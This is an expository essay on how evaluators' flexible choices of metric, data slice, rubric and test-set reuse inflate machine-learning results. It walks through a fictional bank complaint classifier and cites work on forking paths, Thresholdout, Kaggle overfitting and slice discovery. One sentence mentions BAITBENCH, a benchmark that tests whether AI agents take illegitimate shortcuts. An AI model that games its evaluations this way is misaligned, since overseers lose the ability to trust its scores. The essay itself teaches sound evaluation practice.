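# Researcher degrees of freedom in machine-learning evaluation, and the case for pre-specified, automated annotation rules

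## How a machine-learning result is made and where the choices enter

Machine-learning evaluation is the practice of measuring how well a trained model does its task, usually by running it on examples with known answers and summarizing the results as a number. That number depends on the model and on decisions by the people who run the test, such as which examples to count, what to accept as a correct output, and which formula to apply. Such a decision is a researcher degree of freedom if the researcher could defensibly have made it differently. Someone who makes these decisions after seeing how they affect the result can overstate the model's performance without meaning to.

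Psychologists encountered this problem first. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, describes a large collaboration that repeated a set of published psychology studies in 2015. Of the originals, 97% had reported a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would seldom produce, but only 36% of the repeats did. Much of the reform that followed consists of writing down a study's rules before the results exist. In machine learning, a program can also apply those rules to every item.

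### From complaints to a headline number

An imaginary bank wants to answer urgent complaints on the day they arrive. It has 10,000 complaints from the past year, some emails and some transcripts of phone calls. It wants a classifier, which is a program that sorts each complaint into "urgent" or "not urgent".

The team first defines "urgent" in a rubric, the written criteria for labeling the complaints. Under this rubric, a complaint is urgent if the customer has lost access to money, reports a theft or threatens legal action. Annotators then read all 10,000 complaints and label each one urgent or not urgent.

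The team then divides the complaints into three sets. A training procedure uses 7,000 of them, the training set, to adjust the classifier until its outputs match the annotators' labels. The team uses another 1,000, the validation set, to compare versions of the classifier and pick settings, such as how confident it must be before it flags a complaint. The remaining 2,000 are the test set. They stand in for complaints the bank has not yet received, so nobody should use them until the classifier is finished.

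The annotators marked 200 of the 2,000 complaints in the test set as urgent. The classifier flags 220 complaints, including 150 of those 200, so it misses 50 urgent complaints and raises 70 false alarms. A metric is the formula that turns such counts into a reported number, and the team has several to choose from. Accuracy, the share of all complaints that the classifier sorts correctly, is 1,880 out of 2,000, or 94%. Recall, the share of urgent complaints that it catches, is 150 out of 200, or 75%. Precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 150 out of 220, or 68%. Accuracy is the highest of the three, but a program that never flagged anything would still score 90% on it, because 90% of the complaints are not urgent.

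The team can also report performance on a slice, a subset of the evaluation data. Of the 200 urgent complaints, 160 are emails and 40 are phone calls. The classifier catches 134 of the emails (84%) and 16 of the phone calls (40%).

The same program can truthfully be described as "94% accurate", "catching three urgent complaints in four" or "catching 84% of urgent emails". *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a paper on test data leaking into training data, treats any reported score as depending jointly on at least five things: the system, the software that runs the test, the effort put into getting the system's best performance, the population sampled, and whether the system has already seen the test items. Published results commonly give only the model's name and the score.

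### Researcher degrees of freedom

The term "researcher degrees of freedom" comes from Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn's *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). It refers to the decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to gather more, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare, which control variables to include and which measures to combine. Researchers rarely settle all of these beforehand. More often they try several options and report the one that "worked". In roughly 30 articles from one journal, Simmons and colleagues found that researchers who discarded reaction times as too slow set the limit anywhere from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, or used another rule. None of those limits is wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one helps.

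To see how much damage this does, Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments with no real effect. Psychologists conventionally report an effect when the p-value falls below 0.05, which means that data at least this extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time if no effect existed. A researcher who runs one fixed test on random data will therefore report a false effect 5% of the time. Simmons and colleagues started from a design with two groups of 20 observations, gave an imaginary researcher some freedom in the analysis, and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses came out significant across 15,000 simulated samples.

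| Freedom given to the simulated researcher | False positives at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| (a) Test either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| (b) Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| (c) Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| (d) Run three conditions and report all of them or any two | 12.6% |
| (a) and (b) | 14.4% |
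| (a), (b) and (c) | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

They also did it with real people. Students listened to a song and then gave their date of birth, and those who had heard "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than those who had heard a control song (p = 0.040). Every statement in the write-up was true, but it left out a third song, ten other questions the students had answered, and that the experimenters had checked the results after about every ten participants before deciding whether to continue. It also left out that the effect depended on controlling for the age of each student's father, and that p was 0.33 without that control.

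These percentages do not transfer directly to machine learning, where a score often comes with no significance test. But a team with three metrics and two data slices still has several chances at a good score, much like a psychologist with several outcome measures.

### One honest analysis can be enough

The simulated researcher in that study tries one analysis after another. Plenty of real researchers would protest that they ran only one, and Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that this defence does not work. Write *y* for the data, *T* for the test, and φ for all the choices that go into it, such as exclusions, coding rules and the comparison of interest. Leaving aside the textbook case in which only one test is possible, a researcher might do any of these:

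- T(y; φ): fix the choices in advance and run the one test they define.
- T(y; φ(y)): run one test, but settle the choices in the light of the data, so that different data would have led to a different test.
- T(y; φ_best(y)): run many tests and report the best, which is what people usually mean by "fishing".

Gelman and Loken think researchers usually neither fish for results nor fix their choices in advance. The forking paths are the analyses a researcher would have run had the data looked different, even if only one was ever run. Critics who raise the subject sound as if they are alleging fishing, and when researchers truthfully deny it, everyone concludes that they must have fixed their choices in advance.

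Gelman and Loken argue that a p-value already depends on data nobody saw, because it gives the chance of a result this extreme across imaginary repetitions of the study. If the analysis would have changed from one repetition to the next, the calculation has to allow for that, even though it can seem unfair to fault researchers for what they would have done with data they never saw.

They illustrate the point with two 2013 papers from the same psychology journal on how women's behaviour varies over the menstrual cycle. One team compared days 6–14 with all other days. The other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and discarded the rest. Neither team had registered its plan, and each could defend its choice from the literature. If the days that the second team discarded had obscured the pattern in the first team's data, the first team could have adopted the second team's rule and felt that it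 was following standard practice.

The bank's team could take the same route without noticing. It might see the 40% on phone calls, find that the transcripts are full of errors, and report only the emails. It would have done one calculation and had a good reason for excluding the calls. But if the calls had scored well and the emails badly, someone would probably have checked the emails instead, and old emails also have many flaws that could justify excluding them.

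Gelman and Loken add that all this would matter much less with large real differences, large samples and precise measurement. A test set of 2,000 is more reassuring than a psychology experiment with 20 people, but the slice of urgent phone calls has only 40 items. More data also can't correct for a change of rubric or metric, because that changes what the team is measuring.

### Neighbouring problems

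Several other faults produce inflated or misleading results, and they are easy to confuse with this one.

*Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) defines p-hacking as anything a researcher does to turn a non-significant p-value into a significant one. The bank's team would be p-hacking if it compared its new classifier with the old one, got p = 0.08, dropped all complaints under ten words and reported the resulting p = 0.04. Researcher degrees of freedom make this possible, but they exist even when nobody exploits them and even in studies that report no p-value.

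Hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing, means presenting a hypothesis suggested by the results as though it had come first (Kerr, 1998). The team would be HARKing if it noticed that its classifier did unusually well on complaints about credit cards and then wrote an introduction predicting exactly that. In machine learning, HARKing may also take the form of trying many ideas on a benchmark and publishing only the most promising, according to *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021). Stefan and Schönbrodt distinguish it from p-hacking, in which researchers keep the hypothesis and change the analysis, whereas in HARKing they change the hypothesis. They admit that the border is blurred, and searching through subgroups can fall on either side. They hold that both practices raise false-positive rates. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually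 Inflated* (2023) disputes this for HARKing, arguing that a hypothesis invented afterwards affects the theory built on a result but not the statistical error rate.

A model overfits when it learns patterns in its training data that do not hold elsewhere. If one branch manager forwarded most of last year's urgent complaints, the classifier may learn to associate the manager's name with urgency, and it will do worse once the manager leaves.

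Data leakage occurs when information from the test set influences the model, and *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls it the most common cause of inflated numbers. For example, if a customer emails three complaints about the same theft, two may land in the training set and the third in the test set. Splitting the data by customer instead of by complaint prevents this. Researchers' own choices can also cause leakage. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents take illegitimate shortcuts, lists repeated querying of the same held-out data among the ways test information reaches a model. A team that tries fifty versions of its classifier on the test set and keeps the best has overfitted to that set, even though no version was trained on it.

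Fraud is reporting what one knows to be false, such as writing 85% where the program printed 75%. Simmons and colleagues attributed the behaviour they described to ambiguity about the right decision, combined with the wish for a publishable result, and expressly distinguished it from fraud.

### Where the choices enter

Vaccaro's catalogue lists 31 degrees of freedom under seven headings, from selecting the model to reporting the results. It covers behavioural experiments that use AI agents in place of human participants, but most of the choices it lists have counterparts at the bank.

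The bank first chooses which year of data to use, whether to remove duplicates, and whether to keep complaints in other languages. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, note that many published comparisons of methods give no criteria for including data sets, and suspect that some had none. If the classifier is a large language model, the team also chooses the version, the prompt's wording, how much randomness to allow in the output, and whether to count a refusal to answer as an error, leave it out, or ask again.

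Changing the labels in a test set can raise a classifier's score without changing the classifier or any of its outputs. Suppose that 20 of the 26 urgent emails the classifier missed were urgent only because they contained legal threats, and that the test set contained no other legal threats. On reflection, the team decides that legal threats belong with the legal department and were never urgent in the intended sense. Recall rises from 150 out of 200 (75%) to 150 out of 180 (83%). For emails alone, it is now 134 out of 140 (96%).

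Automating the labels does not by itself close this gap. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) used LLM judges, which are language models prompted to do the work of human annotators, to score a fixed set of model answers for signs of misalignment. The reported rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which judge they used and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted.

Researchers then choose a metric and decide how to summarise the results. Nießl and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting patients' survival, varying only which data sets they included, which metric they used, how they handled failed runs and how they averaged the results. Twelve of the 13 methods ranked first or second under at least one of the 288 combinations of these choices.

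That result is hard to reconcile with Vaccaro's view that ordinary benchmarking leaves little room for such searching because its test sets are fixed and its metrics standard. A fixed public test set does remove some choices, usually including the rubric, but researchers still choose which slice to emphasise, how to treat failures and how to combine scores. The bank has no public test set, so its team has all of these choices to make. As Nießl and colleagues point out, someone reading a finished study cannot check when its authors made their choices. A reader who sees 96% recall on emails, with a sensible rubric and a sensible reason for leaving out the phone calls, cannot tell whether the team made those choices before it saw the 75%.

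## How choosing after seeing the results inflates them

If the bank's team did choose its slice, rubric and metric after seeing the scores, the size of the inflation depends on how many options it had and how noisy the scores were. Probability theory gives a first estimate.

### The chance of at least one false positive

Suppose that a new classifier is really no better than the old one, and that the team compares the two on several slices. Each comparison has a significance level *a*, the false-positive rate the team accepts for a single test. A single test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − *a*. If the tests are independent, so that the outcome of one says nothing about the others, all *k* of them avoid one with probability (1 − *a*)^*k*. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

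1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*

With *a* = 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 5% for one test, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. A team that tests 20 slices will more often than not find a "significant" improvement in at least one, even if there is no real improvement in any of them.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, *k*. With 20 tests, each has to reach p < 0.0025, and the chance of any false positive stays at or below 5% whether or not the tests are independent. Because this is strict, researchers who search many slices often prefer to control the share of false discoveries among their findings. Both methods require *k*, and Gelman and Loken's researcher, who ran one analysis but would have run another had the data looked different, has no obvious value to use.

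### The best of several noisy scores

Picking the highest of several scores has a similar effect, even when no p-value is involved. Suppose the classifier's true accuracy is 80% on every slice. Its score on a slice of *n* items will vary around 80% by chance, typically by about one standard error, √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*), which is 1.8 percentage points for 500 items. A slice chosen in advance will score too high about as often as too low, but the highest-scoring of 20 slices will almost always score too high.

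Each score can be written as 80% plus the standard error times *Z*, where *Z* is a random draw from the normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of *k* independent draws is below a value *z* only if all of them are, which has probability Φ(*z*)^*k*, where Φ(*z*) is the probability that one draw is below *z*. The average largest draw is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. Multiplying this average by the standard error gives the expected inflation. For 20 slices of 500 items, that is 1.87 × 1.8, or about 3.3 points.

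| Independent slices | Chance of a false positive at *a* = 0.05 | Inflation of the best score, 500 items each | Inflation of the best score, 50 items each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 23% | 2.1 points | 6.6 points |
| 10 | 40% | 2.8 points | 8.7 points |
| 20 | 64% | 3.3 points | 10.6 points |
| 50 | 92% | 4.0 points | 12.7 points |

The last column is slightly too high because scores on so few items don't follow the normal curve closely. For 20 slices of 50 items, an exact calculation gives 9.9 points instead of 10.6.

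Shrinking the slices inflates the best result more than adding slices does. Going from 10 slices to 20 adds about half a point to the inflation, while cutting each of 20 slices from 500 items to 50 adds about seven. Dividing a fixed test set more finely does both. If a team splits the bank's 2,000 complaints into four slices of 500, the best slice's score will be less than two points too high on average, compared with more than 11 points for 40 slices of 50.

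Choosing among models after seeing their scores inflates results in the same way as choosing among slices. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a paper on rankings of language models, notes that sorting models by score selects for lucky noise as well as ability, even if each model is tested only once, on unseen questions. Companies can also choose among private variants of a model before the ranking begins. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated this for Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of answers. In the simulation, privately testing 20 variants raised a company's best score by about 50 points compared with testing none. Some of such a gain may be real, since variants can differ in quality, but the published score doesn't show how much. Meta tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on a site of this kind before one release, according to *How Sensitive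 Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026).

### When the analyses overlap

These calculations assume independent tries, but a researcher's tries usually share data. "All emails" and "emails over ten words" consist mostly of the same complaints, so a lucky run of emails raises both scores. Because of this overlap, 20 tries inflate results less than 20 independent tries would. For the same reason, testing two related outcome measures and their average in Simmons and colleagues' simulations gave false positives 9.5% of the time, where three independent tests would have given 14.3%.

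Suppose the scores from any two tries have correlation ρ. Each score's error then has a part shared by all the tries and a part of its own. The shared part moves all the scores up or down together, so it doesn't affect which is highest. Only the separate part does, and its standard error is √(1 − ρ) times the score's full standard error. The expected inflation is multiplied by the same factor.

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* estimated such correlations for a family of related models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. Resampling individual questions gave a correlation of 0.46, and resampling whole subjects gave 0.92. If the 20 slices of 500 items had a correlation of 0.46, the inflation would be 2.5 points, about what seven independent tries would produce. At 0.92, it would be 0.9 points, slightly less than from two independent tries.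 Outsiders cannot make this correction for a company's private tests, because they know neither the number of variants nor the correlation.

The paper also found that correcting for hidden tries would seldom change whether a gap between models counts as significant. Of 394 gaps between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard, only three passed an ordinary significance threshold even without the correction. The rest were already too small to establish which model was better.

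Image classifiers also tend to be right and wrong on the same images. Mania, Miller and colleagues (*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, 2019) compared 66 models on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, against 62% if they had made their mistakes independently. Without allowing for this similarity, they calculated that ImageNet's 50,000 test images could measure the accuracy of about 257,000 models, all to within one percentage point, with 95% probability. Allowing for it raised the number of models roughly fourfold. Both figures hold only if nobody uses the test scores to decide which models to try.

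### Selection over noise and selection over estimands

So far every slice has had the same true accuracy, so all the inflation has come from chance. Real slices differ in true accuracy. Suppose ten of the 20 slices have a true accuracy of 75% and the other ten 85%, for an overall accuracy of 80%. With 500 items per slice, the best score will average about 87.5%. With 50,000 items per slice, it will average about 85.2%, and adding more items will not bring that average below 85%.

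The 7.5 points between 87.5% and the overall 80% therefore have two sources. About 2.5 points come from selection over noise, the picking of a score that luck has raised. These points shrink as the data grow, and they disappear if the team tests the winning slice again on fresh data. The other five come from selection over estimands, the picking of a quantity whose true value is favourable. An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, and "accuracy on this slice" is a different estimand from "accuracy on all complaints". In general:

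reported score − quantity of interest = (reported score − true value of what was measured) + (true value of what was measured − quantity of interest)

More data shrinks only the first bracket. The classifier in the earlier example caught 84% of urgent emails and 75% of all urgent complaints. If it really is better on emails, testing it on a million more complaints would confirm the 84% figure. That figure may be the right one to report if the bank will use the classifier only on emails, but it misleads readers who take it as a measure of performance on all complaints.

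Choosing the metric can have a much larger effect than choosing the slice. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study of how widely people share posts on social media. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can be close to 100% accurate, because very few posts reach ten. A model that predicts the number of re-posts accounts for about 35% of the variation between posts (its R²). Both figures come from the same data and the same kind of model. A researcher who tried both might publish the first as a success and discard the second.

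Choosing after seeing the results can inflate them even when the test set is not used until the end. Hofman and colleagues imagine a researcher who wants to show that a survey can predict depression in teenagers. The researcher tries several survey questions as the measure of depression, and several school years, and keeps the combination that gives the best results. All of this can be done on the training and validation data. The final test score will then be accurate, but for a problem the researcher chose because it was easy.

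As *SOTA or Luck?* notes, correcting a score for the bias that comes from picking the winner does not show that its metric measures the right thing. A multiverse analysis reports the results of all the defensible choices together, so readers can at least see how much the results depend on which choice is made.

### Reusing the same test set

Choosing among noisy test scores can inflate results more when a researcher uses each score to decide what to try next. Mania and colleagues compare the theoretical limits. For *k* models fixed in advance and *n* test items, the largest error in the test scores is on the order of √(log *k* / *n*). If each model can depend on the scores of earlier ones, the error can reach the order of √(*k* / *n*). Ignoring constants, with 1,000 models and 50,000 items, this is about 1 percentage point in the first case and about 14 in the second.

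Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how an ordinary procedure can cause this problem. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 variables each and labeled them at random, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Half the examples formed the training set and half the holdout set, another name for a test set. An imaginary analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label was fairly strong and had the same sign in both sets. The analyst then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set into a classifier that predicted labels by vote. It scored over 63% on the holdout set but 50% on new data, because each variable matched the holdout labels slightly by chance and the vote combined these chance matches.

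Dwork and colleagues' remedy is the reusable holdout, in which analysts never see the holdout data and can only put questions to a program that does. Their main version is called Thresholdout. An analyst submits any quantity that is an average over items, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the program does the following:

1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it returns the training figure. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
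3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing any individual's record. No single holdout item has much influence on the answers, so the analyst cannot learn the quirks of the holdout set and build a classifier around them. Dwork and colleagues proved that, with a large enough holdout set, all the answers will very probably be close to the true values until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided few of them reveal overfitting.

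In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy, although its threshold allowed answers to be off by up to four points. In a second experiment, where 20 of the variables carried real information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

Thresholdout protects the accuracy of each answer but doesn't check whether the question was sensible. It can give the bank's team an accurate figure for recall on emails, and another accurate figure after the team drops legal threats from the rubric. Errors are also larger on small slices of the data. Urgent phone calls make up 2% of the bank's test set, so recall on them is the number correctly flagged, as a share of all complaints, divided by 0.02. An error of 0.1 percentage points in that share becomes an error of five points in recall.

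### What happened in 120 competitions

Few machine-learning researchers use anything like Thresholdout. Many test on the same public data again and again, so in theory their scores could be badly inflated. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, looked for that inflation in 120 classification competitions on Kaggle, a website where organisations post prediction problems.

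Kaggle divides each competition's test set into a public and a private part, usually at random. Contestants submit predictions for the whole set without knowing which items are in which part. During the competition they see only their public scores and can use them to improve their models. The private scores, released at the end, decide the winner. If contestants overfit to the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

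Public scores in machine-learning competitions were mostly not inflated relative to private scores. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores rose together in nearly equal steps. The exception did not have a properly random split. One of the competitions had more than 35,000 submissions. In two of the four largest competitions, the top 10% of submissions, which had the most opportunity to adapt, showed gaps of about one point between public and private scores. In one of those two, the private scores were higher.

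Roelofs and colleagues did not rule out overfitting. In many competitions the gaps were larger than a simple model of chance would predict, especially among the top submissions. But with nearly 200,000 test items, even a tiny gap is statistically detectable. The five competitions with large average gaps had faulty splits or very little data, such as a public test set of 90 items or recordings from only seven people. They suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum. They didn't study competitions where the task was to predict a number rather than a category, and they lacked the data to separate overfitting from chance for metrics other than accuracy.

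Newly collected test sets support the same conclusion. *Datasets*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes how Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, by following the original procedures. Every model scored lower on the new images, by an amount equal to about five years of progress. But models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. If years of reusing the old test sets had produced the improvements, the newest models should have lost the most, and they did not. The chapter attributes the drop to slight differences in the images.

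### Why reuse did so little damage

Moritz Hardt, who worked on the reusable holdout, the ImageNet comparison and the Kaggle study, argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Statisticians advised researchers to lock test sets in a vault, but researchers put them on the internet, where some were downloaded millions of times. The article, written for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, previews his book on the subject.

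He explains what worked by arguing that benchmarks rank models reliably, even though the scores themselves do not carry over from one data set to another. Researchers trained the main ImageNet-era models from scratch on ImageNot, a data set made to differ from ImageNet in almost everything but size, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This makes sense if most changes between test sets affect all models alike, as when harder photographs lower every score but leave the differences between models intact.

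The similarity that Mania and colleagues measured is one reason why reusing test sets did less damage than it could have in theory. *Datasets* gives another, the leaderboard principle. Researchers mostly publish a model only when it clearly beats the previous best, so small lucky gains and failures attract little attention. Blum and Hardt turned this habit into an algorithm called the Ladder, which announces a new score only if that score beats the best so far by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. Contestants then learn very little from a failed attempt, and the announced best score provably stays accurate.

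Hardt does not extend this reassurance to current language models. They train on much of the internet, so one model may have seen more training data relevant to a benchmark than another. Many of their benchmarks also combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model can change the order of the top models.

### How far the reassurance reaches

Even for the older benchmarks, this is evidence about selection over noise. According to *Datasets*, the people who create a benchmark choose the outcome to predict, the way to sample the data, the scoring function and, where annotators label the data by hand, the rubric. Kaggle contestants choose none of these. They can submit thousands of models, but they cannot exclude phone calls from the data or change the rubric so that legal threats no longer count as urgent.

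The method Roelofs and colleagues used could not have detected such choices anyway, because it compares two scores for the same quantity. Suppose the bank's team had randomly split its test set into public and private halves, looked at the public half, and decided to report only emails. Recall on emails would be about 84% in both halves, apart from chance variation. The gap would be close to zero, so the result would look sound by the Kaggle standard.

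Hardt's point about rankings has the same limit. The ranking of models held steady when researchers changed the images but kept the same task and scoring method. When Nießl and colleagues also varied the scoring, nearly every method could rank at or near the top.

The bank team's test set is also too small to count among the reassuring cases. It has 2,000 complaints, a fifth of the suggested minimum, and recall depends on only 200 of them.

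## Slice boundaries drawn after looking at the errors

A team that evaluates its own model can divide the test set however it likes, unlike Kaggle contestants, who have to accept the organisers' division. The team often divides it after reading through the model's mistakes.

Researchers have good reason to report slices, because an average can hide a group for which the model fails. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, trained a classifier on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They measured its log loss, a penalty that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the right answer. The loss averaged 0.35 overall, but 0.22 for women, 0.41 for men and 0.56 for people with doctorates. Giving everyone a 50% chance would have scored 0.69, so the loss for people with doctorates was closer to that of guessing than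 to the classifier's overall average. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, cite a better-known case, in which commercial facial recognition systems were much less accurate for women with darker skin. That finding changed how people assemble data for facial recognition.

### What is free in a slice

To define a slice, a researcher picks an attribute, such as age or question length, and usually a cut-off. The researcher also sets a minimum size and decides whether to merge or drop small groups. According to *CASPER* (2026), one search method can return a large number of slices, depending on how much of the data it requires a slice to cover. The researcher must also decide how much worse than average a slice must be to count as a failure. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as one whose average loss exceeds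 the overall average by more than ε, a threshold the researcher must supply.

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Errudite*, give the example of a claim that a model is bad on "long questions", which leaves open how long is long. Suppose that two models, A and B, answer the same questions, and that a researcher measures length in tokens (words or pieces of words):

| Definition of a "long question" | Questions | Model A correct | Model B correct | Better model |
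|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 15 tokens | 300 | 200 (67%) | 210 (70%) | B |
| More than 20 tokens | 150 | 95 (63%) | 90 (60%) | A |
| More than 25 tokens | 50 | 25 (50%) | 30 (60%) | B |

The order changes twice because A is better only on questions of 21 to 25 tokens, where it gets 70 out of 100 right and B gets 60. Someone who prefers A can define a long question as one of more than 20 tokens, and few readers will find that odd.

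These gaps could easily be chance, since none is much larger than one standard error. But A might really be better under one definition of "long" and B under the other two, and then the disagreement would remain even with far more data.

### Ten reconstructions of one error group

Slices described in words leave researchers even more room for choice. Wu and colleagues built Errudite, a tool in which researchers define groups of errors by writing precise queries. They tried it with four graduate students and six industry researchers or engineers, each of whom had developed one to six question-answering models. In 90-minute sessions, the participants analysed BiDAF, a model that answers questions about a Wikipedia passage by selecting a stretch of its text.

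Their first task was to reproduce an earlier error analysis. BiDAF's creators had sorted 50 of the model's wrong answers into groups by hand. The participants read the published description and wrote queries to find the same groups among all of the model's errors on a standard data set. One group was "imprecise answer boundaries", in which the model finds roughly the right place but returns too many or too few words.

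The participants thought this group was easy, and rated their confidence that they had matched the original definition at 4.8 out of 5 on average. But their versions covered between 13.8% and 45.2% of BiDAF's errors, with an average of 30.9%.

One participant counted an answer as a boundary error if it started and ended within two tokens of the correct one, which covered 22.1% of the errors. Another required a word-overlap F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.7, which covered 13.8%. If the correct answer is "1679" and the model returns "in 1679", the two-token rule counts it as a boundary error but the overlap rule does not, because the F1 score is only 0.67.

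Participants were less sure about other groups. They rated their versions of a group of errors involving several sentences 2.8 out of 5. They also disagreed about what a "paraphrase" error was. Some thought it meant that the question and the relevant sentence expressed the same idea in different words, while others thought it meant that the model's answer paraphrased the correct one.

No participant had a reason to prefer a large group or a small one. A researcher with such a reason could present imprecise boundaries as a minor problem or as nearly half of all errors, and defend either figure. Ten people are too few to establish how much experts disagree in general, but a researcher needs only two defensible definitions to have this choice.

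The analysis they were reproducing had a typical sample size. Wu and colleagues surveyed ten papers, picked at random from leading conferences, that examined errors by hand. The papers used samples of 50 to 200 errors, with a mean of 85.5, and four used only 50. Such samples often covered less than 5% of a model's errors. If 30% of all errors belong to some group, a random sample of 50 will typically give an estimate between 17% and 43%, even if everyone agrees on the group's definition.

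A query avoids this sampling error because a program can apply it to every item. It can also cover the items the model got right, which matters because a model can do well on a group that looks prominent among its errors, as one of Errudite's queries showed. But someone still has to choose the numbers in the query, and can do so after seeing the result each one produces.

### Searching for slices by machine

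A program can also look for the slices itself. Slice Finder, the system that Chung and colleagues built, starts from a table that lists each item's features, such as country and age, and the model's loss on that item. Its more thorough search works as follows:

1. It divides numerical features into ranges, such as ages 20 to 29. If a feature has too many different values, it keeps the most common ones and puts the rest into an "other values" bucket.
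2. It forms every slice that has a single condition, such as "country = Germany", and compares the model's average loss on that slice with its average loss on all the other data.
3. It divides the difference by the typical spread of the losses. The result is the effect size, and a value of 1 means that the averages are one standard deviation apart. It sets aside slices whose effect size is below a threshold, *T*.
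4. It sorts the remaining slices from largest to smallest and tests each for statistical significance. It uses Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the groups have the same size or spread.
5. It reports the slices that pass. To those that failed either check it adds another condition, such as "country = Germany and age 20 to 29", skipping any new slice that lies inside one it has already reported. It then returns to step 3, and stops when it has found as many slices as the user asked for or has none left to try.

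On the census data, the top five slices included married people (14,065 people, effect size 0.58) and people with a capital gain of exactly 3,103 (94 people, effect size 0.87). A quicker search based on a decision tree returned one slice of seven people and another of five. Most users would reject slices that small, but they would be setting any minimum size after seeing the results.

A search like this can involve thousands of slices, so it needs a correction for multiple tests. Chung and colleagues compared the Bonferroni correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and alpha-investing. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false discoveries among the results it accepts. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, compares the *i*-th with *i*/*m* times the chosen rate, and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. Suppose five slices have p-values of 0.001,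 0.012, 0.025, 0.035 and 0.2. At 5%, Bonferroni requires each to be below 0.01, so one slice passes. Benjamini–Hochberg compares them with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so four pass.

Both methods require the number of tests, which isn't available in advance in Slice Finder, so it uses alpha-investing instead. Alpha-investing starts with a budget of error probability. Each test draws on the budget, and each significant result adds to it. Slice Finder uses its whole remaining budget on every test, on the assumption that the large slices it tests first are the most likely to be real. The results therefore depend on the order of the tests, and an early test without a significant result can leave no budget for later ones.

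Chung and colleagues found alpha-investing slightly more accurate than the other two on the census data. Their account of the errors is confusing, however, because they call Bonferroni conservative but also say that it had a high false-discovery rate. A conservative correction should let through fewer false discoveries. Their better argument is that, of the three, only alpha-investing works when a user keeps asking for more slices.

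None of these corrections covers everything Slice Finder does. It uses the same data to discard slices with small effects and to test the rest, and it does not count the discarded slices as tests. If it examines 1,000 slices and tests only the 30 with the largest effects, chance partly determines which 30 it tests, so a correction for 30 tests is too lenient. Users can also change *T* with a slider after seeing which slices appear.

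In *SubROC*, Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) guard against slices that look bad only by chance by searching for slices in one part of the data and testing them on another. In their experiments, they split each data set at random into four equal parts, one each for training the model, searching for slices, testing the slices and evaluating the results. To test a slice, they draw 1,000 random subsets of the testing data with the same size and the same ratio of positive to negative items as the slice. The p-value is the share of those subsets on which the model does at least as badly as it does on the slice. They then apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg that remains valid however much the slices overlap.

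They compared a plain search, which looked only for the worst performance, with a full search that also favoured large slices with a balance of positive and negative items. The table gives their results when they measured performance by ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive item above a random negative one.

| Data set (items) | Plain search: average size of top five | Plain search: top five that passed the test | Full search: average size of top five | Full search: candidates that passed the test |
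|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census (199,523) | 25 | 1 of 5 | 6,753 | 99 of 100 |
| Adult (48,842) | 27 | 0 of 5 | 6,492 | 77 of 100 |
| Bank (45,211) | 22 | 0 of 5 | 311 | 22 of 100 |
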